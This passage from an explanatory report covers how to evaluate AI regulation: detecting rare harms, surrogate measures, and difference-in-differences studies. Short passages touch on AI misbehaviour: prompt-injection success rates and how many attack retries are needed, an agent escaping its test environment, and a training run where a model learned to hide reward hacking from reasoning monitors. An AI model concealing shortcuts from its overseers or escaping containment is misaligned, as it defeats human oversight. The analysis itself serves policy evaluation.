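Under the statistical rule of three, if no catastrophe occurs in a given number of years, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the annual rate is about three divided by that number. After five years without a catastrophe, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.6 a year. After 30 such years, the rate could still be one every ten years. A country would need 300 years without a catastrophe to show that the rate was below one per century. The real rate may be far lower, but the absence of catastrophes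 can't show how much lower.

The rule of three works for any repeated trial. If testers try 3,000 attacks on a model and none succeeds, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar attacks would succeed. Testers can run 3,000 attacks in a day, so tests are an attractive substitute for waiting for harms to appear. But the result applies only to similar attacks, and real attackers will try things that the testers did not think of.

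### Why halving a rare harm takes decades to detect

An evaluator could instead count a wider class of serious incidents. Suppose there are two a year before a rule and the rule cuts them to one. The evaluator wants at most a 5 per cent chance of detecting a rise or fall when the rate has not changed, and an 80 per cent chance, known as the test's power, of detecting a real halving. These requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, which add up to 2.80, so the expected gap between the rates before and after the rule has to be 2.80 standard errors wide.

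Counts with larger averages vary more, which makes them awkward to compare. But the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 0.5 unless the average is very small. Baguley, in *A quick method for performing power analyses on Poisson counts*, recommends this approximation for rough calculations. The calculation below assumes n years of data before the rule takes effect and n years after.

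1. The evaluator expects 2n incidents before the rule and n after it.
2. The gap between the square roots is √(2n) − √n, or 0.414√n.
3. Each square root has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gap has a standard error of √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.707.
4. The gap must therefore be 2.80 × 0.707, or 1.98.
5. Setting 0.414√n equal to 1.98 gives √n = 4.78, and n is about 23.

For a rule that began in 2026, the evaluator would need records going back to 2003, long before frontier models existed, and could not report until 2049.

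The same steps work for any yearly rates, a before the rule and b after it. The number of years needed on each side is 3.92 / (√a − √b)².

| Incidents a year before | Incidents a year after | Years of data needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 109 |
| 2 | 1 | 23 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.23 (about 12 weeks) |

Evaluators rarely get to choose how long they wait, so it is often more useful to calculate the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance of detecting in the time available. With two incidents a year before the rule and five years of data on each side of it, the minimum detectable effect is a fall of about 86 per cent. With ten years on each side, it is about 69 per cent. If a rule halved incidents, a five-year study would detect the fall only about a quarter of the time, so "no significant change" is the most likely finding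 even for a rule that works well. Evaluators should calculate the minimum detectable effect before collecting any data, and should not start a study that could detect only an implausibly large effect.

These figures are also optimistic. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* explains that the amount of data a study needs depends on the size of the difference and the variability of the measurements. AI incidents probably vary more than the calculation assumes. A single flaw in a popular model might cause ten incidents in one month and none for the next two years. Growth in AI use would also change the baseline over the 46 years.

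Counting more common, milder cases can hide a halving of deaths, as with child-resistant caps. Frequent events can be measured quickly, but the evaluator still has to show that their rate changes with the rate of the harm.

### The test that a stand-in has to pass

A stand-in measure can replace a direct measure of the harm only under two conditions. First, the rule must affect the harm only through the stand-in, so that once the stand-in's value is known, knowing whether the rule applied gives no further information about the harm. The statistician Ross Prentice set out this criterion for medical trials in 1989. Second, the link between the stand-in and the harm must be the same under the rule as in the data from which the evaluator learned it.

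A stand-in measure must do more than predict the harm, as heart doctors discovered in the late 1980s. They knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra, irregular beats. Several drugs suppressed those beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that the drugs would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that idea.

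The investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 of them (75 per cent), and only those patients went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. Everyone who took a drug in the main trial had therefore already done well on the stand-in measure.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking matching placebos (3.0 per cent), or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The *Preliminary report* (1989) put the risk of death at 2.5 times the placebo rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped giving both drugs. The final tally, according to NEJM Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. *Wide Spectrum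 of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the investigators continued with a third drug but had to stop that trial too, because more patients were dying on the drug even though it suppressed irregular heartbeats.

Nobody cheated, and the stand-in was a reasonable choice because irregular heartbeats were a warning sign. But the drugs also reduced survival in some other way, which the investigators could not identify at the time, and this harm outweighed any benefit from a steadier heartbeat. Tracking more symptoms would not have revealed the harm, because non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about as common in both groups. Only the deaths showed it, and there were enough of them to show it within a year. A regulator of frontier AI will not have enough cases of a rare or slow harm to detect it that quickly.

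Something similar could happen with a rule that makes developers block dangerous laboratory questions. Suppose models go from refusing 70 per cent of such questions to refusing 95 per cent, but the people with the worst intentions respond by downloading an open-weight model, which they can run without filters or anyone watching for suspicious requests. The refusal rate would improve while the danger stayed the same. The danger could even grow, because the developer would lose its chance to spot those people and report them.

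*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors extended the findings of CAST to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. Likewise, an evaluator who finds that a test score fails to predict fraud should not assume that it also fails to predict cyberattacks.

### Combining several stand-ins

Some harms are common enough to count but take years to appear. A biased hiring tool can lower someone's earnings for decades, but a government that has to review a hiring rule after three years can't wait for pensions data. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measures into one forecast of a late outcome.

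The method needs two data sets. The older set records the early measures and the late outcome, and the evaluator uses it to fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measures. The newer set records the early measures and who was under the rule. The evaluator applies the formula to everyone in the newer set, then compares the average forecast for people under the rule with the average for people outside it.

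In the simplest version, the evaluator multiplies the effect on each early measure by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older data, each extra maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with a rate 0.3 percentage points higher. The forecast effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points. Because the weights come from data, the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether maths matters more than reading.

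The forecast is correct only under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness* means that people under the rule and people outside it are alike, apart from differences that the evaluator has measured. Random assignment guarantees this on average.
- *Surrogacy* is Prentice's criterion, applied to the early measures taken together.
- *Comparability* means that people with the same early results go on to the same late outcomes in both sets of data.

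Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues describe a company that judges advertisements by clicks. For informative advertisements, clicks correlate with purchases, but a misleading advertisement can attract many clicks from people who have no interest in the product. The company can detect much of the deception by also measuring how long visitors spend on the website. The researchers make the same argument about schools that teach to the test.

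Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s whose long-run effect they already knew. In Riverside, welfare recipients were randomly assigned, 4,405 to the programme and 1,040 outside it. The programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over the next nine years. The researchers set the long-run Riverside results aside, learned the link between early and late outcomes from 13,725 people at three other sites, and used it to make forecasts for Riverside.

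| Data used for the forecast | Forecast effect on employment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Surrogate index, first three months | 1.1 |
| Surrogate index, first 18 months | 6.1 |
| Average effect over the first 18 months, assumed to last | 11.7 |
| Actual result over nine years | 6.4 |

The programme's effect faded, so the simple assumption that early gains would last was badly wrong. Yet it is a common shortcut. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, practitioners sometimes use the term "surrogate index" for just a short-run effect multiplied by a conversion factor. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a targeting policy built on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice, while estimates from a surrogate index matched the results from 18 months of actual revenue.

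The Riverside forecast was less secure than its accuracy suggests, because almost all its precision came from the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. Surrogacy looked plausible once the index covered more than a year of data, but the data failed the test for comparability, and people in Riverside did slightly worse than people elsewhere with the same early results. Without the surrogacy assumption, the 18-month data showed only that the effect was between a loss of 18.6 points and a gain of 12.4. Without the comparability assumption, the range was a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4. An evaluator with only the two sets of data cannot test either assumption. Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a library of indices that have already matched long-run results in several studies.

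Short-term measures can be particularly misleading when a hidden cause affects both the measure and the long-term harm. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change can raise short-term engagement with a product but lower long-term retention, which researchers call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out a method meant to handle such hidden causes. Among AI developers, the hidden cause might be a careful culture. Careful companies may both score well on safety tests and have few accidents, which would closely link scores and accidents across companies. But a rule that forced careless companies to raise their scores would not necessarily make them more careful or reduce their accidents.

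No older dataset records the late outcome for AI catastrophes, so nobody can estimate the weights. The method is more promising for harms such as fraud, account theft and unfair rejections, which happen often enough to link with test results. An evaluator could learn which early measures predict fraud and treat that as support for using them on more serious misuse, but only modest support, because a fraudster and someone planning an attack with a pathogen want different things from a model.

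### Candidate stand-ins for AI rules

Developers already write about several possible stand-ins for these harms. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, published a template for safety frameworks that follows the EU's code of practice and has headings for security, the effectiveness of safety measures, and monitoring after release. The case for each measure below rests mostly on reasoning about how harm happens. There is little if any evidence that a change in one of these measures leads to a change in real harm.

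| Stand-in | Why it may track harm | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|
| How well safeguards resist misuse | Blocked attempts can't do damage | Train on the published test; refuse harmless requests too |
| Time to detect and fix a fault | Attackers have less time to use it | Start the clock late; close cases with superficial patches |
| Security of model weights | Thieves could run the model without safeguards | Limit what the testers may attack |
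| Near misses | Some harms begin as events that usually end safely | Stop looking, or relabel events |

One common test of resistance to misuse measures how often prompt injection succeeds, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Google published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan in which such attacks succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 8.5 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

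The meaning of that gap depends on the harm. If a criminal sends the same hidden instruction to a million agents, the rates imply 7,000 victims for one model and 85,000 for the other, so the score tracks the harm closely. The safer model offers much less protection if an attacker can keep trying and needs to reach one valuable target only once. If the rates are per attempt and attempts are independent, the attacker has an even chance of success after about 8 tries against Astra and about 100 against Argon. With automated attacks, 100 tries may take minutes.

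Scores from different tests are not comparable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo, another prompt-injection test, but this does not show that Grok is 47 times as vulnerable as Argon. The card also reports a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests to agents, and says that a filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Direct requests are the easiest to catch, and a determined person would disguise them. A better measure would be the number of hours a skilled outsider needs to get past the safeguards with methods the developer has not seen. The evaluator should publish this number beside the share of harmless requests the model refuses, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

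One measure is the time taken to detect and fix a fault. If attackers exploit a fault 10 times a day, fixing it in 10 days instead of 30 prevents 200 attacks. This measure has little value when an attacker needs only the first day to do the harm.

Average detection time can also make a company look worse for monitoring more carefully. Suppose a company found ten faults last year, an average of 5 days after they arose. If it then improves its monitoring and finds two more faults that had each been there for 200 days, its average rises to 37.5 days. An evaluator should group faults by when they arose, where the records allow it, and have someone check that a sample of the fixes work.

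A regulator could measure the security of a model's weights by hiring specialists to try to steal them and recording how far they get. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and strip out its safeguards. The result would depend heavily on how much time the specialists have and which systems they are allowed to access, so a company that negotiates those terms would partly determine its own result.

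The link between stolen weights and harm also weakens with time. If the best open-weight model stays about three months behind the best closed ones, as in Raschka's count, a thief gains only about a three-month lead, though that may matter a great deal for some attacks. Secure weights protect the public best when nobody can download an equivalent model, and one can become available without the company doing anything.

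A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an agent that breaks out of its test environment and is caught before it reaches anyone else's computers. The attack on Hugging Face began with this kind of escape, so such escapes can lead to real damage. Near misses are more common than disasters, so data on them accumulates sooner, but the counts depend on what share of them is reported.

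A rule can also change the ratio of near misses to disasters. Suppose there are 200 escapes a year and 1 in 50 leads to a serious attack, for a total of four attacks. The state then gains the power to order emergency shutdowns, and the rate falls to 1 in 100. There are still 200 escapes a year, but only two serious attacks. An evaluator who counted only escapes would wrongly conclude that the rule had no effect. Counting near misses works for rules meant to prevent escapes, but evaluating rules meant to contain them requires measuring how far each escape got.

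### When the measure improves and the target does not

Once a measure has consequences for the people it measures, they have a reason to improve the number in whatever way is easiest. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Google has described a case where this happened without anyone intending it.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. One example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced Google's safety work on that model, which included an account of a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as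 well as the work itself.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) highlights figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61 per cent less often in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have concluded that it was becoming much more honest in its work.

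Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silent. If shortcuts rose in line with the features, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the ones the model mentioned would have fallen by only 10 per cent, from 888 to about 801. That is a far smaller fall than the one in the vocabulary, so the model may have learned to describe its shortcuts in other words.

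In a similar Google run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The run was small and not part of any product, and the features of the solutions are a stand-in for shortcuts, so the exact sizes may not carry over to larger models, but the direction is what matters for a regulator. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

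Suppose a law required developers to scan their models' reasoning and report how many passages mention cheating or deception. A company with a high count would face questions from officials and journalists. Its easiest response would be to train its models against the same signals, and within a year the published count might fall by 61 per cent while officials lost one of their best sources of warning. The measure used in CAST failed because the drugs acted by a route that nobody was watching, but here the pressure to lower the count would itself break the link between the count and actual cheating or deception.

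Google could see the problem because it had a second measure, based on the work rather than the reasoning. Evaluators can do the same by pairing proxy measures that a company would have to game in different ways, such as a developer's own test results and the results of attacks that an outside team keeps secret. If only one improves, the evaluator should read a sample of the underlying cases before trusting either.

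## Comparing places with and without the rule

Even with a measure that tracks harm closely, evaluators still have to estimate what would have happened without the rule, and comparing the years before and after it is a poor way to do that. Wilder and Zhou (2025) point out in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that if an organisation's results were already improving when it adopted an AI system, the system can look helpful even if it slowed the improvement.

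*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared the risk from deepfakes in the three months before and after each of 22 events, including state laws, platform bans and the EU's AI Act. Risk rose sharply around Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, and the paper suggests that forgers learned from it. But forgers' tools may have been improving for other reasons, and the study had no unaffected group to separate the two explanations.

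*Difference-in-differences* uses places without the rule as a comparison group. The evaluator measures how much harm changed in places with the rule and subtracts the change in the comparison group.

1. Choose the outcome and its unit.
2. Choose a comparison group that faces the same outside pressures but that the rule does not reach.
3. Plot both series for as many years before the rule as the records allow, and look for another comparison group if the two were already drifting apart.
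4. Subtract one change from the other.
5. Test the design by repeating the calculation where the answer should be zero, such as in a place that never had the rule, on a harm the rule can't affect, or with a false start date. Economists call these placebo tests.

Suppose a state requires voice-cloning services to label their output. The number of voice fraud victims there falls from 12 to 9 per 100,000 residents. In other states, which have no such rule, the number falls from 6 to 4.

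effect = (rule state after − rule state before) − (other states after − other states before)

effect = (9 − 12) − (4 − 6) = −3 + 2 = −1

If the state had followed the trend in the other states, its rate would have fallen from 12 to 10 per 100,000. It fell to 9, so the rule seems to have spared one person per 100,000.

Comparing how outcomes changed in places with and without the rule relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that both groups would have changed alike without the rule. The groups can start at different levels, because subtraction removes any difference that stays constant. But nobody can check the assumption for the years after the rule took effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. Earlier years offer only indirect evidence.

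### When the unit decides the verdict

An evaluator who compares percentage changes in the same fraud figures reaches the opposite conclusion. Fraud fell by a third in the other states. The same percentage fall in the state with the rule would have taken the figure from 12 to 8. The actual figure was 9, 12.5 per cent higher than expected, so the rule appears to have made fraud worse.

Both calculations are done correctly. The first assumes that whatever reduced fraud elsewhere would have prevented two cases per 100,000 people everywhere, and the second assumes that it would have prevented a third of cases everywhere. An evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the results can choose which conclusion to report.

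Whether to compare absolute or proportional changes should depend on what else affects the harm. If banks across the country install a filter that blocks a third of fraudulent transfers, fraud will fall by the same proportion in every state. If the police close down a gang that was robbing about two people per 100,000 in every state, the rate will fall by about the same amount in each.

Earlier data can help the evaluator choose between comparing percentage changes and absolute changes. Suppose that in the years before the rule, fraud fell from 16 to 12 in the state that later adopted it and from 8 to 6 elsewhere. Fraud fell by a quarter in both places, but by 4 in one and 2 in the other, so the trends were parallel only in percentages. When two groups start at different levels and harm is changing, the trends can't be parallel in both units. With this history, the evaluator should use percentages,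 even if the result is unwelcome.

The choice between the absolute and proportional methods matters much less when the comparison group starts at a similar level. If fraud elsewhere had fallen from 11 to 8, the absolute method would show no effect and the proportional method would show harm 3 per cent higher than expected. When no such group exists and the earlier data do not favour either method, the evaluator should report both results. If they point in opposite directions, the comparison can't show whether the rule helped.

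The calculation can produce impossible values when an outcome has limits. If 1 per cent of small firms receive complaints, and the share among large firms falls from 5 to 3 per cent, parallel trends in absolute terms imply that the share among small firms would have fallen to minus 1 per cent.

In 2012 a US reform moved mid-sized investment advisers from federal to state oversight, and a published difference-in-differences study found that client complaints against them rose. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) shows that the study's estimates of what complaint rates would have been without the reform fell below zero. A model that kept the rates within possible limits showed a slight fall in complaints after the reform.

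### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

A well-known dispute over a comparison group concerns restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window from 16 January 1998. Cities within the county could decide whether to make the display compulsory, and by the end of that year 80 per cent of the restaurants in one large sample were in cities that had done so.

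Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent, and that restaurants with an A earned about 5 per cent more than those with a B. But inspectors might have become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which neither restaurants nor inspectors controlled.

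They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They also compared hospital admissions for food-related illness with admissions for digestive disorders unrelated to food hygiene, such as ulcers. In 1998, admissions for food-related illness fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent elsewhere in the state. Using their full model, they estimated that the grades reduced these admissions by 20 per cent.

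Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world then adopted restaurant grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later found that officials or commentators had cited the illness finding in 61 per cent of the debates they identified.

Ho and colleagues had meant to build on the finding. While designing a randomised trial of grades in the Seattle area, they calculated that hospital admissions varied too much for the trial to detect even a 20 per cent fall. To learn why Los Angeles had been so different, they collected data on admissions from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports back to 1964.

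They reproduced the original result using the original years, but longer records showed that illness in Los Angeles had peaked around 1994, during one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. The main cause appeared to be contamination at one large egg ranch in Southern California. Five counties warned the public about raw eggs, and egg producers tightened their safety practices. Northern California had no overall increase in illness, so most of the comparison group had no outbreak to recover from.

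Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did have the outbreak but did not grade restaurants. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Between 1997 and 1999 the rate fell by 8.2 cases per 100,000 in Los Angeles and by 9.3 in Orange County. If the rate in Los Angeles had fallen as much as in Orange County, it would have been 1.1 lower in 1999. With only one county for comparison, this is not evidence that the grades did harm, but it does suggest that most of the fall in Los Angeles had another cause.

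Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the original model to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, although none had changed its policy. The model showed a fall of about 24 per cent in those counties, compared with 27 per cent in their reconstruction of the Los Angeles result.

They also found a fault in the model. It allowed foodborne and other digestive admissions to follow separate trends in Los Angeles but forced them to share one in the comparison area. On a logarithmic scale, where 0.1 is roughly 10 per cent, foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, and other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 or 0.09 in both. The correct effect is therefore close to zero. The model replaced the comparison area's two trends with their average, a fall of 0.05. As a result, foodborne admissions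 seemed to have fallen by about 0.15 more in Los Angeles than in the comparison area, and other digestive admissions seemed to have risen by about 0.14 more. The model added these two errors together to get an effect of 0.28.

Correcting the model did not remove the effect in every comparison. The corrected model still showed a fall of about 18 per cent in the original years compared with the rest of California. The estimated fall shrank to about 10 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance, when Ho and colleagues also counted illnesses from campylobacter, another leading cause of food poisoning.

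### What a null result leaves open

The grades may have prevented some illness, despite the results from Ho and colleagues. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California from 1995 to 1999 and estimated that compulsory grades reduced illness by 4 per cent. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 21 per cent to a rise of about 17 per cent, which includes the original finding. With data from 1993 to 2009, the interval narrows to between a fall of 18 per cent and a rise of 4 per cent. A 20 per cent benefit is therefore unlikely, but a 10 per cent benefit is still possible.

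*The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* (2017), an earlier version of the work, reported that better designs lacked the power to detect even substantial effects. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness are few and come in clusters. In 2014 one outbreak linked to a poultry producer sickened 490 Californians and put 38 per cent of them in hospital. Those patients may have accounted for nearly a fifth of the state's foodborne admissions that year, so one outbreak can change the measure by as much as the grades supposedly did. An evaluator who had calculated the minimum detectable effect first would have looked for a more common outcome, such as laboratory-confirmed salmonella, which was about eight times as common in Los Angeles as salmonella admissions.

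Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title. They reported that the fall in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested a spillover, an effect of the rule outside its legal scope, as one possible explanation. For example, a restaurant chain might have cleaned its kitchens in Orange County as well as in Los Angeles. If the grades cut illness by 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by 15 per cent in Orange County, subtracting one from the other would leave only 5 percentage points.

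The outbreak is a better explanation for Orange County's decline than a spillover from Los Angeles, though a spillover is possible. Salmonella in Orange County fell by 18 per cent in 1996, more than a year before Los Angeles introduced grades. In 1998 it fell about twice as fast there as in Los Angeles, but a spillover should have a weaker effect than the rule that causes it. Ho and colleagues also tested for regional spillovers and found none.

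A comparison group is hard to choose because nearby places, which share the same shocks as the place with the rule, are also the most likely to be affected by it. Distant places are less exposed to these spillovers but may not experience a local shock such as an outbreak. An evaluator should run both comparisons and, if they disagree, look for evidence about the cause, such as when each place began to improve.

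### Lessons for AI disclosure rules

The hospital finding is now too weak to support much of a case for an AI transparency law, although scholars had held up the Los Angeles grades as a model of successful disclosure. The evidence on inspection scores and restaurant revenue still stands, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine it, and it suggests that disclosure can change what businesses and customers do.

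Even a solid finding about restaurant grades would transfer poorly to SB 53, because diners can see a grade in the window and eat elsewhere, while few people will read a frontier developer's safety framework before using its chatbot.

A flaw in one AI model can cause harm through thousands of products, much as contaminated eggs from one ranch can cause illness through many kitchens. Suppose a flaw in a popular model causes a wave of fraud in the states where businesses use it most, and the developer fixes it in the month that one of those states starts requiring disclosure. An evaluator who compares that state with others where the model was rare will credit the law with the drop in fraud that the fix caused. The evaluator should choose comparison places that rely on the same models, and check whether harm was already falling from a peak.

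### Rules that start at different dates

States rarely adopt a rule on the same day. This can help an evaluator, who can compare early adopters with states that have not yet adopted the rule, but a standard calculation can use these differences in timing in a way that gives a wrong estimate. In the invented example below, the number of incidents the rule prevents rises by 2 each year it is in force, and nothing else changes.

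| Year | State A (rule from 2025) | State B (rule from 2027) | State C (no rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 2026 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 2027 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| 2028 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

Suppose an evaluator estimates the rule's effect in State B by comparing 2025–26 with 2027–28, using State A as the comparison group. Average harm falls from 20 to 17 in B and from 17 to 13 in A. Subtracting A's change from B's gives −3 − (−4) = +1, so the rule seems to have increased harm in B, even though it worked equally well in both states. Using State C as the comparison group gives the correct estimate, a fall of 3.

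The usual statistical model, two-way fixed effects, adjusts for each place's normal level and for changes that all places share in a given year. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that its estimate is an average of many two-group comparisons, including some that compare places adopting the rule with places that already have it. A widely used method by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna avoids those comparisons. It estimates the effect separately for each group of places that started at the same time, compares them only with places that do not have the rule yet, and then averages the results.

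This matters for frontier AI laws because California, New York and Illinois adopted theirs at different times. An evaluator who used California as the comparison group for Illinois would repeat the mistake in the table.

### Only one or two places with the rule

Jin and Leslie had records from a county of millions of people, but only one county had introduced the grades in 1998, and everyone in it had lived through the same outbreak. Records from more patients there would not have solved this problem. Treating each person as independent evidence produces a confidence interval that is much too narrow.

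Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber proposed using the comparison places to estimate how much a place's outcome varies when no rule changes. Suppose harm in one state falls by 8 more than the average of 19 comparison states. If the change in some of those 19 differed from the average by 10, a gap of 8 is unremarkable. If none differed by more than 5, the state with the rule has the largest gap of the 20, which would happen by chance one time in 20. With only nine comparison places, that chance is never below one in ten, so even a very large effect can't be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

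States with no AI law may be hard to find, since at least 40 passed an AI bill between 2020 and 2025, according to UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* But many of those laws deal with matters such as funding, so an evaluator should sort states by whether they have a rule on the harm in question. A state that only funds AI research can still serve as a comparison for a rule on cloned voices.

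States that adopt rules also differ from those that don't. Preliminary results in UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* show that laws in neighbouring states predict whether a state passes its own. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* describes California, New York and Illinois as having relatively young populations, strong public finances and Democratic control. These differences don't bias the comparison if their effect on the outcome is constant over time. But if younger people take up new AI tools faster, incidents could grow faster in those three states regardless of their laws, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the faster growth to the laws.

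An average effect across several states can also hide the fact that a rule worked in only one of them. Economists are still developing methods for this problem, and *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) proposes ways to estimate the effect in each state and the uncertainty of each estimate.

### Weak tests of earlier trends

Evaluators usually check parallel trends by testing whether outcomes in the two groups followed different trends before the rule, and they proceed if the test finds no significant difference. But when the data are noisy or cover a short period, the test can miss a difference large enough to produce the whole estimated effect.

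Suppose that before the rule took effect, incidents in the state were falling by one a year faster than elsewhere, and we estimate that gap with a standard error of 0.8. A conventional test would detect the gap only about a quarter of the time. If the trend continued, the state would have three fewer incidents relative to elsewhere by the rule's third year, even if the rule did nothing. Jonathan Roth has shown that such tests often have little power, and that relying only on designs that pass them can make the bias worse.

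Evaluators do better to ask how badly parallel trends would have to fail to overturn the finding. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth developed a formal method for this, and a rough version needs only arithmetic. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a rule prevented 4 incidents in its first year, with a confidence interval from 2 to 6. Before the rule, the gap between the two groups never changed by more than 1.5 incidents in a year. If the gap could have changed by that much again for other reasons, the interval widens to between 0.5 and 7.5, and the rule still appears to have helped. If it could have changed by twice as much, the interval runs from −1 to 9, which includes zero. The evaluator can then report that the finding holds if the gap changed for other reasons by as much as its largest yearly change before the rule, but not if it changed by twice as much.

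This check is only as reliable as the earlier record. The years Jin and Leslie used began after the outbreak peaked, so a check confined to them would have missed the largest disturbance.

### Early studies of AI rules

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI rules. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes, a large site for such deepfakes, shut down a week later. The study treats the two as a single event.

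The researchers measured weekly posts and newly active contributors in the deepfake sections of three other websites. They compared each section with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site that had closely tracked the deepfake section before the events. After the events, the deepfake section on one site received 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control, and 111 more new contributors. Another site showed an increase in its AI-generated category but no significant change in two related ones. A request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, received about 3,300 more posts a week.

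Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events mainly moved activity elsewhere. Some movement is likely, but their figures suggest it can't be the whole explanation. MrDeepfakes, the closed site, had recorded 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Even if its last months were much busier, the increase on the first site alone was probably larger than MrDeepfakes' entire weekly volume. Growth in AI image-making could account for the rest. Sections for ordinary pornography would not show that growth, so the synthetic control could easily have been too low even if it fitted well before April.

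Activity on the first site also began to rise in mid-March, before the House vote and around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, so people may have been reacting to the British rules or anticipating the American ones. When the researchers moved the start date back to 16 March, the increase in posts was about the same. The 4chan test included only ten sections, so its p-value of 0.10 was the lowest possible. The study is good evidence that posting on these sites did not collapse, but weak evidence that the law increased it. The researchers also found no sign that the sites were taking images down, so the results are little evidence of what the law could do once authorities enforce it.

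*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) covers far more places with a rule. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 US states passed laws that ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections or require campaigns to disclose it. The researchers collected text and images from the websites, emails and X accounts of 12,977 candidates, and used detection software to estimate how much of each campaign's content was made with AI.

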